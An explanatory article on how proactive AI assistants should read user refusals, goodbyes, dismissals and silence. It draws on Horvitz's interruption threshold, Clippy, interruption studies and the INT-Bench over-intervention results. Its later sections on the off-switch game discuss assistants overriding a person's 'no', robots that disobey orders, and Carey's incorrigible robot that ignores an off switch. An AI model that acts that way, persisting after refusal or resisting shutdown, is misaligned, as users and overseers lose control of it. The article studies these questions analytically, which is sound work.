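# How proactive assistants should interpret and honour user refusals and demands to disengage

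## Assistants that act unprompted and how people turn them away

A proactive assistant is an AI system that starts conversations, makes suggestions or takes actions when nobody has asked it to at that moment. It may notice a conflict in someone's calendar and offer to move a meeting, or go through their email overnight and prepare a briefing for the morning. A reactive assistant responds only when someone sends it a message, as ChatGPT did at first.

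People can disengage from a reactive assistant by no longer typing. A proactive assistant may send another message anyway, so people need a way to turn it away, and the assistant has to recognise the refusal and respond properly. Here, "offer" means any unprompted message, suggestion or proposed action that a person might turn away.

The words "at that moment" matter in the definition because people often ask in advance. Someone who orders a weather summary for seven each morning has requested every one of those messages and knows what will be in them. A request to keep an eye on a house move is much looser, and the assistant decides when to write and what to say. Its messages are still offers, because the person may not want a particular one, or may stop wanting any of them once the move is over.

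### Current products and their off switches

OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse to Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse did research each night based on the user's past chats, stored memories and feedback, then presented the results as cards in the morning. A user who had connected a calendar might find a draft meeting agenda or a reminder to buy a birthday present. OpenAI warned that some cards would be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. Such a card is a false alarm, meaning an offer of help when the person wants none.

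Pulse's controls differed in how much they turned off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the product's help page, lists a thumbs-down button for single cards and a "curate" box where users could write what they did or did not want to see the next day. Pulse could read Gmail and Google Calendar only if the user switched that on. Turning off "Show Pulse in new chats" removed the cards from the main conversation window but left them in the sidebar. To remove Pulse entirely, users had to turn off "Reference memories in Suggestions". That setting's name did not mention Pulse, and turning it off also stopped ChatGPT from using its memories in any other proactive suggestion.

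At least one subscriber could not turn Pulse off. In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *"PULSE" Please Remove/ disable this feature on mobile ... PRO user*, Vaughn asked the company to remove the feature and threatened to move to a competitor. Another forum member pointed to the memory settings. Vaughn answered that this did not seem to help, and that OpenAI's automated support agent had said there was no way to opt out of Pulse or hide it. Vaughn had plainly refused the feature and kept receiving its cards, but one complaint is not enough to establish whether the off switch was absent at the time, faulty or just hard to find.

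OpenAI has since announced Pulse's retirement. It now directs people who liked the daily updates to scheduled tasks, which users set up by asking for them. OpenAI says one lesson of Pulse is that proactive features are most useful when users can steer them.

OpenAI's newer product, Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, goes much further than a morning set of cards. Dots are agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as talk about them. Each has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that a dot can monitor ongoing work and then suggest the next step or complete it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the examples of a dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer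 event and helps rearrange the shifts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) add that on 28 October, in a beta test, dots began proactively texting some American users through the ordinary messaging app on their phones. Unprompted messages can be welcome. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, had long been sceptical about agents but described being amazed by the notifications that arrived after a minimal setup and no further input.

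According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user can pause a dot at any time and choose what it may do on its own. A dot also asks for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an activity view that shows background work and lets the user stop or redirect single tasks without pausing the whole assistant. On the same day, it opened dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Dots were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch but are now on by default.

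Meta introduced its own agent, Muse, three weeks before dots appeared. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse remembers details a person mentioned only once and uses them to make unprompted suggestions. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It keeps working after the person closes the app, and comes back when something changes or it needs permission. Users decide which apps Muse may connect to and whether it may only read their email or also send it. They can disconnect a service, tell Muse to forget something, and review a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Meta's announcement does not describe a way to turn off only the suggestions, though the product may have one.

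Both companies rely heavily on having the agent ask for approval before actions such as sending an email or spending money. This protects people from unwanted actions but does little for someone who did not want to hear from the assistant at all, because a request for approval is one more unprompted message. When Pulse came out, Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* said that not everyone would want a proactive chatbot and mentioned Clippy, the animated paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office.

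### Five signals, from a demand to silence

A person can also turn an assistant away without opening a settings menu. The signals they can give, from most to least explicit, are a demand to disengage, an explicit refusal, a goodbye, a dismissal and silence.

Ruth runs a small team, and her assistant can read her calendar and write to her colleagues. On Tuesday morning it finds that Thursday's budget meeting overlaps with her dentist appointment. It sends a message to her phone, offering to ask the four other people to move the meeting to Friday.

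Suppose Ruth writes back, "Stop it and go away." This is a demand to disengage, meaning an instruction to stop talking, acting or watching, or to go away, however it is worded. It is clearly a refusal and clearly applies now, but its scope is unclear. The assistant may still be reading her calendar, and it may be halfway through comparing car-hire prices because she asked it to an hour ago. Her words could cover the calendar, the car hire, both, or every message from the assistant until she speaks to it again. If it had already written to a colleague about Friday, stopping immediately would leave that person waiting for an answer.

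If Ruth writes "No thanks" instead, she has given an explicit refusal, which means words or a setting by which a person declines an offer or a kind of offer. She could also have refused beforehand with a do-not-disturb rule, such as one that bars calendar messages before noon. The assistant should leave the meeting where it is, at least for now, but it can't tell from those two words why she refused. She may object only to Friday and be glad of a slot on Monday. She may have cancelled the dentist already. Or she may dislike having software write to her colleagues at all, in which case an offer next week to move a different meeting would be just as unwelcome.

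A goodbye ends a conversation without necessarily answering what came up in it. Suppose Ruth was already chatting with the assistant about a report when it mentioned the clash, and she replied, "OK, I'm off, bye." The chat is over, but her "OK" might accept the offer to move the meeting or just be something people say as they leave. It is also not obvious that a goodbye on Tuesday morning rules out a text that afternoon. This rarely came up with chatbots that only answer, because they did nothing after the conversation ended. An agent that works between conversations can end the chat when the user says goodbye and still text them later.

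Ruth might also dismiss the message, meaning she closes it or swipes it away without giving a reason. A dismissal shows that somebody handled the notification, but not why. She may have read it and decided against the idea, or gone to fix the clash herself. She may have been on a call and meant to come back to it. Many people also clear several notifications at once, in which case the swipe has nothing to do with the meeting.

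Last, she may do nothing. Silence is the lack of any response to an offer or a question, whether or not the person saw it. She may not have seen the message, as her phone could be in a bag or out of battery. If she did see it, she could be thinking it over, checking with the dentist, or assuming either that the assistant will do nothing without an answer or that it will go ahead unless she objects. As Thursday gets closer, waiting for a clearer signal also becomes a decision.

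This order ranks the signals by how explicit they are, which may not match how strongly Ruth feels. She may type "go away" in mild irritation, or angrily swipe away an offer because she has dismissed the same one every day for a month.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant that acts on such signals can wrongly continue after the person has refused, or wrongly stop when they still want help.

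Suppose an assistant notices that Ruth's Thursday meeting clashes with another commitment and offers to move it to Friday. She says "No thanks", meaning that the meeting should stay where it is. The assistant wrongly persists if it assumes she objects only to Friday and suggests Monday, then Wednesday. Moving the meeting anyway would be a more serious error. The assistant can also give up too soon. If Ruth swipes the suggestion away during a call, intending to return to it, and the assistant never mentions the clash again, she finds out on Thursday, five minutes before she is due in two places.

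If the assistant carries on, the burden falls on Ruth. Another message costs the company almost nothing, but she has to read it and refuse again, or write to four colleagues to put the meeting back, when her first refusal should have been enough. If a second refusal works no better, she can only hunt through the settings or give up the product, which is roughly where Vaughn ended up with Pulse. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, a commentary by an investor and blogger, warns that assistants which are too proactive will probably annoy people into turning them off, though Siegler thought that Muse and Dots struck the balance well in early use. But a company loses out only when people leave, so it is unaffected by the burden on those who stay and put up with the extra messages.

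An assistant that goes quiet can hurt Ruth too. She can often fix this by asking it for help, but not when she doesn't know there is anything to ask about. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, presented help in such cases as the attraction of Pulse, promising it "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". Siegler's examples include a reminder to answer a message by its deadline, and tedious jobs that people put off until it is too late. An assistant that took every swipe as final would miss many of these chances to help.

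With the same information, an assistant can usually pester people less only by dropping more offers they would have wanted later. If it repeats every offer that Ruth swipes away, it will catch the times when she was just busy but pester her the rest of the time. If it never repeats one, it won't pester her, but she will sometimes miss something she needed, such as a dentist appointment. To reduce both errors, it would need to know more about what she meant by swiping.

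### Two readings of a refusal

People disagree about how an assistant should interpret even a clear "no". The evidence reading treats a refusal as information about what the person wants, which the assistant weighs with everything else it knows. On this reading, Ruth's "no" makes it less likely that she wants the meeting moved, but a later message from the dentist confirming Thursday could be reason enough to ask her again.

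Under the command reading, a refusal is binding whatever the assistant believes about the person's interests. The assistant leaves the meeting where it is, even if it has good reason to think Ruth will regret it.

How should a proactive assistant work out what a person has turned down, and for how long, from a demand, refusal, goodbye, dismissal or silence? What should it do while it is still unsure?

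## Deciding whether to interrupt

An assistant that makes fewer unwanted offers gives people less to refuse. Before it messages Ruth about her budget meeting, it has to estimate how likely she is to want help and how much the message would disturb her if she doesn't. Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for weighing the two in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" describes software in which either the person or the computer can take the next step.

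### The threshold for an offer

The assistant can make an offer or stay quiet, and Ruth may or may not want help. That gives four possible outcomes, and Horvitz assigns each a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Here are some invented utilities for Ruth, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Ruth wants help | Ruth wants no help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes the offer | 8 | 5 |
| The assistant stays quiet | 6 | 8 |

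If Ruth wants help, the offer improves her situation from 6 to 8, a gain of 2. If she doesn't, the offer is a false alarm and worsens her situation from 8 to 5, a loss of 3.

The assistant can't see which column it is in, so it works with p, the probability that she wants help given everything it has observed. On average, offering gains her 2 with probability p and loses her 3 with probability 1 − p. The offer is worth making when 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.6. With b for the benefit of wanted help and c for the cost of a false alarm, the general threshold is:

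p* = c / (b + c)

Suppose Ruth is now on a call, and an unwanted message is worth −6 to her instead of −3. The threshold rises to 6 / (2 + 6), or 0.75. If the assistant estimates p at 0.7, an offer before the call is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 to her on average. During the call it is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4. The assistant should therefore send the message before the call but hold it during the call, even though its estimate of what she wants has not changed.

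Horvitz notes that the costs and benefits depend on circumstances. An unwanted offer does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and less when the screen has room to show it without covering their work. But leaving someone without help they want is worse when they are in a rush. So being busy can raise or lower the threshold. If Ruth's busy morning doubles the benefit to 4 as well as the cost to 6, the threshold goes back to 0.6.

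Somebody has to choose the numbers in the formula. A company that wants people to use its assistant more may set c, the cost of a false alarm, too low, because Ruth bears most of that cost. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, so the assistant would make an offer even when it estimated an almost 80% chance that she didn't want it.

### Asking before acting

Horvitz adds a third option, asking the person what they want. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but is slightly worse than a wanted one because the person has to answer.

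The message to Ruth is a question, so asking still has a benefit of 2 and a loss of 3. Suppose the assistant could also move the meeting without asking. If she wanted that, it would save her the trouble of replying and be worth 3. If she didn't, she would have to write to four colleagues to put the meeting back, a loss of 12. With these numbers, the assistant should stay quiet when p is below 0.6, ask when it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and move the meeting only when it is above 0.9.

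The middle range shrinks when Ruth is on a call. If the penalty for a needless question is now 6 and the other numbers stay the same, asking is the best choice only when the probability is between 0.75 and about 0.86. At 0.88, the assistant would therefore ask her when she was free but move the meeting without asking when she was busy. This follows from the penalties, but many people would find it alarming. A designer who wants approval for certain actions has to require it separately, as OpenAI does by making a dot ask before sensitive actions.

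### Where a refusal enters the sum

Ruth's "No thanks" mainly lowers p. Suppose p was 0.8 before the offer, so that in 100 similar situations she would want help in 80. She might refuse in 8 of those anyway, because she was in a hurry or misread the message. She would refuse in most of the other 20, say 18. Of the 26 refusals, 8 would come when she did want help, so p falls to 8 / 26, or about 0.31, well below the threshold of 0.6.

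A refusal can also raise c, the assistant's estimate of how much an interruption bothers the user. "Stop messaging me during calls" is little evidence of whether Ruth wants the meeting moved, but it shows that interruptions bother her more than the assistant had assumed. "Go away" might indicate both that she doesn't want the meeting moved and that she minds interruptions more than assumed.

The fall in p concerns one meeting, and a new fact, such as a message from the dentist, could reverse it and justify another offer. A higher c raises the threshold for offers on any topic.

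However, neither change makes a refusal final. As long as c is finite and help would have some benefit, the threshold stays below 1. Even if a false alarm did 98 units of harm and wanted help brought 2 units of benefit, the assistant would offer again once it was more than 98% sure. Using the rule therefore means adopting the evidence reading of a refusal. To make a refusal binding, as the command reading requires, a designer has to remove the offer from the assistant's options before it applies the rule.

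### LookOut

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, a program that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook's email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely they were to want their calendar or a new appointment. He initially trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked a question, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the person to correct.

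In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud. The person could decline by closing the email or by saying "no", "not now", "nah" or "go away", and in each case the character nodded and disappeared. That got it off the screen quickly, but "not now" leaves room for a later offer, while "go away" may not.

If the person didn't reply, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut's estimate was higher, or when the microphone picked up signs of thinking such as "hmmm". Horvitz wanted it to act like a courteous butler who can tell when someone is too busy to answer.

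LookOut kept learning from how people used their email. If they opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as an example of one relevant to scheduling. It weighed the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting using default settings, unless the user changed them. So LookOut could learn that certain emails rarely called for a calendar, but a person who found its questions unusually annoying had to adjust the settings.

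### From Lumière to the Office Assistant

Microsoft had already released a more famous assistant, the paperclip, in January 1997. It drew on research that Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described in *The Lumière Project* (1998). They began that research in 1993 by studying how well human experts could do the assistant's job.

In that study, people worked on tasks in Microsoft Excel. They were told only that an experimental help system would follow their activity and sometimes offer advice. In fact, the advice came from experts in another room, who watched a copy of the screen without knowing what the tasks were. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure whether they were right and whether help would be useful.

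Users took the experts' bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their task. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed correctly, and sent more advice like it. An assistant that treats every accepted offer as a success could make the same mistake. With practice, the experts offered advice more cautiously and phrased it conditionally, such as "if you are trying to do this, then...".

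The Lumière prototype for Excel used a Bayesian network, a model that uses what a program can observe to estimate the probability of things it can't. It looked for actions such as searching through several menus, undoing an action and pausing after a burst of activity. None was conclusive, since someone might pause because they were stuck or because a colleague had walked in. The program estimated which of about 40 problems the person might have and how likely they were to want help right then.

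When that likelihood passed a threshold, a small window appeared. It included a slider, which the researchers called a "volume control", for changing the threshold. If the person ignored the window, it closed by itself after a brief apology, and the prototype offered no more unprompted help until its estimate of the most likely topics changed. People could therefore turn down an offer by carrying on with their work.

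Little of this reached the Office Assistant. Horvitz and colleagues list what the 1997 version lacked:

- It kept no persistent profile of the user and did not estimate their competence.
- It considered only a few simple, recent actions, not patterns of events over time.
- When someone typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing.
- It did not use the probability that a person wanted help, or the expected utility of helping, to decide when to step in.

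The Bayesian part of the Assistant worked only when people asked it something. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that a fairly simple set of rules made the character appear with unprompted tips. The researchers worried when they heard of this plan. They had hoped that Office would adopt their method for choosing when to interrupt, along with windows that people didn't have to dismiss.

### Why people disliked the paperclip

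The best-documented mistake involved letters. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a memoir by a manager who worked on Office at the time, calls it "really the mistake". When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant said that they seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a complicated series of options they mostly didn't need.

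The Assistant had probably guessed the task correctly, since someone who types "Dear" and a name is usually writing a letter. But p in Horvitz's rule is the probability that the person wants help, and most people can start a letter without it. A confusing set of options also reduces the benefit of accepting, which raises the threshold further. Word's rule included none of these factors and responded to the same keystrokes every time.

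The missing user profile probably made things worse. Lumière's profile recorded which tasks someone had completed and which help topics they had read, so that Lumière could adjust its help to their skill. Without a profile, the Assistant had less information for distinguishing experts from beginners. Restoring it would not by itself have stopped Clippy from offering help after users refused, because the profile Horvitz and colleagues describe recorded skills, not refusals.

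The memoirist and Horvitz disagree about how much the technology was to blame. According to the memoir, the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands and possible decisions. The memoirist was also hurt when the Microsoft researcher behind the method told a journalist that Office had used too little of it. Horvitz's account fits the 1998 paper, in which the Bayesian system gave help only on request. But because Office 97 never used Lumière's method to choose its interruptions, its failure doesn't show whether people would have preferred a version that did.

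Despite Clippy's reputation, Microsoft did test it and let users turn it off, according to the memoir. In tests in several countries, users often praised the feature. Technically skilled people were much more hostile. Some wanted to switch it off immediately, while others thought it might suit someone less experienced. A short laboratory session may also miss how irritating it is to see the same tip for the twentieth time, though the memoir does not offer this explanation.

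The paper clip character may have been part of the problem. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reported on a thesis by Stanford student Luke Swartz, who interviewed Word users and tested different on-screen agents in an experiment. Swartz wanted to know whether the whole idea of an on-screen assistant was flawed or Microsoft had carried it out badly. He judged the default character "almost a textbook case of what not to do".

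### What an interruption costs

The c in Horvitz's rule depends partly on interruptibility, which means how disruptive it would be to interrupt a given person at a given moment. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured this by interrupting people at different points in a task.

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch videos of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. The researchers then predicted that an interruption would do the least harm at the boundaries that most people agreed on, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the most harm in the middle of a step.

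They then had 16 students edit documents, summarise short films and search the web. A news story sometimes filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it before continuing. Depending on the trial, the story appeared at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment or a random moment, or it didn't appear at all. The students rated each trial on scales from 0 to 5.

The students were 56% more annoyed and 49% more frustrated when the software interrupted them at the bad moments than at the good ones. They rated it 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the good moments. The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

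Interruptions at random moments also scored worse on average than those at good moments, with annoyance 43% higher. But with only 16 students, the difference between the two was statistically significant only for time pressure. The experiment gives a solid reason to avoid the worst moments, but weaker evidence that an assistant needs to find the best ones.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested 50 people on shorter tasks, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. One group had to deal with news summaries and questions about shares in the middle of these tasks, while the other did the same extra work between tasks. Those interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much. Since each task took only about half a minute, waiting a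 few seconds for the task to end could prevent much of the harm.

Speed can be a misleading measure, though. In Mark, Gudith and Klocke's *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), people finished interrupted work faster than uninterrupted work, with no loss of quality. They seemed to make up for the interruptions by working harder, and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the interruption concerned the same subject as the work. A company that measured only how much its users got done could conclude that interruptions were harmless or even useful.

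However, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (2010), a working paper, reported the opposite result on both speed and stress, as its title indicates. How an interruption affects speed probably depends on the work and on how much people can speed up, so a single c for everyone would be a poor guess.

These results also apply only partly to an assistant's offers. Adamczyk and Bailey, like Bailey and Konstan, told people to deal with each interruption immediately, so nobody could say "not now". The interruptions were unrelated to what people were doing, so nobody could benefit from a useful suggestion. The experiments therefore show how timing changes how disruptive an interruption is, but not how often people want one or how much a second offer annoys someone who has refused the first.

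### Holding a message for a better moment

To use these findings, an assistant has to detect a good moment to interrupt as it happens. Adamczyk and Bailey had a person watch each student's screen and trigger the interruptions by hand. Software later learned to detect the boundaries between tasks. Notifications delivered at those boundaries caused less frustration than notifications delivered immediately, although the software had trouble telling major boundaries from minor ones.

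Other systems used signals from outside the task. Microsoft's page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists several prototypes that Horvitz's group built between 1998 and 2001, including Priorities, which sorted incoming email by urgency. Priorities could check someone's calendar for meetings, use a camera to see whether they were looking at the screen, and listen for conversation. But a person who tells such an assistant to stop watching also takes away information it was using to avoid interrupting at bad moments.

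LookOut used a simpler method and gave people time to read an email before offering help. Horvitz had timed how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut based its delay on the length of the text.

However, an assistant can't wait forever. Under a policy called bounded deferral, it holds a message until a good moment arrives or a time limit runs out. Adamczyk and Bailey suggested something similar for urgent notifications. The system would look for a suitable moment in the time available, then use the least intrusive signal that would get the person's attention.

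Suppose the assistant finds Ruth's clash at 9.10 on Tuesday, while she is on a call, and the dentist charges for cancellations after noon on Wednesday. It could set a deadline of 11.30 on Wednesday for telling her and watch for a gap between meetings. If her call ends at 9.40, it tells her then, and she has lost nothing by the half-hour delay. If she is in meetings until the deadline, it interrupts one of them.

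But a deadline does not make every message worth sending, so the assistant has to check at the deadline whether the message is important enough to send at a bad moment. The offer was worth −0.4 during a call, given a probability of 0.7, a benefit of 2 and a harm of 6. If those numbers have not changed by the deadline, the offer is still worth −0.4 and the assistant should drop it. If the message would save Ruth a cancellation fee and the benefit were 4, the offer would be worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and interrupting her would be justified.

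Deferring an offer also helps only if the person might want it later. "Not now" can be a request to wait for a better moment. But if Ruth said "No thanks", an assistant that repeated the offer at the next gap in her calendar would still be pestering her.

### How language models time their help

A modern assistant may have no explicit p or threshold. Instead, a language model reads the situation and generates either a message or a decision to wait. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents INT-Bench, a test of how such models behave, which was released in July.

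In INT-Bench, one language model plays a student who works through a problem in writing. Another plays the teacher and sees this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher can wait or step in with a message, but it can step in only once. Teo and colleagues used 1,500 problems, divided equally among mathematics, faulty code and brain teasers. The teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

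On average, the teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, after seeing only 18% of the student's reasoning. Without help, the student got 43% of the answers right, so many of these interventions were unnecessary. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception and often left the student alone on these problems.

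The interventions raised the student's score. About 25.5% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5.4% did the reverse. But they did not reliably help the student with a new problem that needed the same skill, perhaps because many of the messages more or less gave away the answer.

When the teachers could read all of the reasoning and learn whether the final answer was right before deciding, they stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those that the student had solved. Without that information, they rarely waited to find out more. Teo and colleagues also tried telling them to intervene only if truly necessary, but got broadly similar results.

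Horvitz's rule suggests one possible reason. If a false alarm does no harm, p* is 0, and interrupting is worthwhile whenever there is any chance it will help. INT-Bench's scores measure correct answers, not annoyance, and the simulated student couldn't be annoyed. A model trained mainly to produce helpful answers might well have learned to treat silence as a failure, though Teo and colleagues did not test where the habit came from.

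For comparison, 25 volunteers each played the teacher on six puzzles from a set of 30 brain teasers. They stepped in on 74% of puzzles, after seeing 74% of the reasoning on average. On the same puzzles, the models stepped in on 94% of them, after 24% of the reasoning.

The student would have failed 24 of the 30 puzzles, so frequent help was reasonable. The models and humans differed more clearly on the six it would have solved, where the models interrupted 72% of the time and the humans 37%. When another 25 volunteers saw the full reasoning and the result, they still commented on 40% of the solved puzzles, whereas the models commented on none. Some volunteers praised the student or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step. An interruption can therefore be worthwhile even when the person doesn't need the answer, and an assistant that only predicts failure would miss those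 cases.

INT-Bench doesn't test how a model responds to a refusal, because the game ends after one intervention and the student has no way to decline it. Newer models may also time their help differently. But the results make it hard to rely on a model to decide when to interrupt, especially early in a task, when it has little information.

### Players who turned away an eager tutor

In *Oops, Not Now*, a study by Li, Maram and colleagues (2026), real people turned away an assistant with a similar habit. The researchers built the assistant, PEARL, for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, in which several processes run at once and have to be coordinated. PEARL could explain a player's mistake and show how other players had handled a similar position.

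By default, PEARL sent a message whenever a player made a new link between two parts of the puzzle. It did not repeat messages for the same link, but had no minimum gap between messages. Ten people with computer science degrees used PEARL on one level of the game and an older tool called Community on another. Community showed them other players' solutions to interpret for themselves.

Most participants preferred Community. The average frustration score was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with Community, although overall workload was about the same. Four participants named PEARL's interruptions as a drawback. One, who otherwise valued its help, complained that it "gives you feedback every single time you make updates", including unfinished ones. Another said it gave the answer before they had asked.

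The players who disliked the interruptions rarely objected to the advice, and several found PEARL's explanations useful when they had asked for them. But three of the ten found some responses generic or repetitive, and one received a comment too late to be useful, about an element they had already removed. With ten players and two tools that differed in many ways, Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the frustration came from the interruptions.

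PEARL's trigger had the same weakness as Clippy's rule about letters. A new link showed that the player was doing something, but not that they were stuck, and it often came in the middle of a longer plan. Most players looked for help only after failing several times, so repeated failure would have been better evidence that they wanted an offer of help, and the end of a failed attempt would probably have been a better moment to make it. The right number of failures would still vary, since one player opened the tools out of curiosity and another only after getting stuck repeatedly.

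Players could switch off the unprompted messages in a sidebar and keep the rest of PEARL, but at least five of the ten minimised or abandoned the whole tool during play.

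## Is a refusal evidence or a command?

Even if a refusal is only evidence of what Ruth wants, an assistant that aims to benefit her, and may have misjudged what she wants, usually does better for her by obeying. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this holds. This weakens what seems a good objection to the evidence reading, which is that under Horvitz's rule a confident enough assistant could move Ruth's meeting even after she had said "No thanks".

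### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a person, and the robot moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person. Switching off is worth 0 to them and the action is worth U, but the robot is unsure of U.

If the robot acts without asking, the person gets E[U] on average. Without their help, then, the best it can achieve is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, and the person knows what U is and chooses well, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. They get E[max(U, 0)] on average, and

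E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative, because the person can stop the bad actions and allow the good ones, while a robot deciding alone must either risk the bad actions or give up the good ones.

Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering moving her budget meeting to Friday, which is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Moving the meeting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Asking her first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she will refuse in the bad cases, which are then worth 0 instead of −20.

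Suppose Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20, or 7 − 13e. Asking is better than acting without asking only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

The same limit applies once she has answered. If Ruth is wrong 10% of the time and says no, the probability that the move is good for her falls from 0.7 to about 0.21. Moving the meeting would then be worth about −14, so the assistant obeys. If she were wrong half the time, her "no" would carry no information, and the assistant would move the meeting anyway.

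Few people are that unreliable about their own meetings, but the limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure the move is good for her, it should ask only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If she is wrong 5% of the time and refuses, the assistant would still put the chance that the move is good at 84%, and would move the meeting against her wishes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with its next best option, the robot gains this much by waiting:

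Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how much more likely they are to allow an action as its value to them rises. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is less certain and the person's choices follow their interests more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error.

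In this model, whether the robot defers depends on how much it trusts the person's judgement and doubts its own. Designers can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective.

### What obedience costs

Some researchers argue that a good assistant should sometimes disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. They proved that if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot acting on its best estimate of their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. The more mistakes the person makes, the greater this advantage eventually becomes, although the robot takes longer to learn.

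The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. When Milli and colleagues left some of the things the person cared about out of the model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still did better than a fully obedient one. An assistant whose model of Ruth includes only her concern about calendar clashes has the first, more dangerous kind of error. If she refuses because she dislikes having software write to her colleagues, the assistant cannot represent that reason and may treat her refusal as a mistake.

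As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys all orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

An assistant may also know something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. It can raise this to 1.75 by running old code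 without asking and asking only about new code.

This is a reason to ask less often, but not to ignore an answer. Garber and colleagues also show that if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the whole decision to them. Ruth's assistant can usually tell her what the dentist's email said. Partial explanations are less dependable. Garber and colleagues found that limited communication sometimes made the best policy less deferential.

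### When the assistant is wrong about itself

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the off-switch argument fails when people most need the switch. In Carey's example, a programming error gives the robot a 10% chance of having a plus sign instead of a minus in its formula for the person's reward. The robot doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, it takes an action that reduces the person's reward by 50. The average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in any case, since the maximum gain is 2.

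Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot can learn something about the person from the order to stop, but it uses this in the wrong formula and carries on. Carey also doubts that a trial period would catch every such error. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one could predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the trial, and then always choose the bad action.

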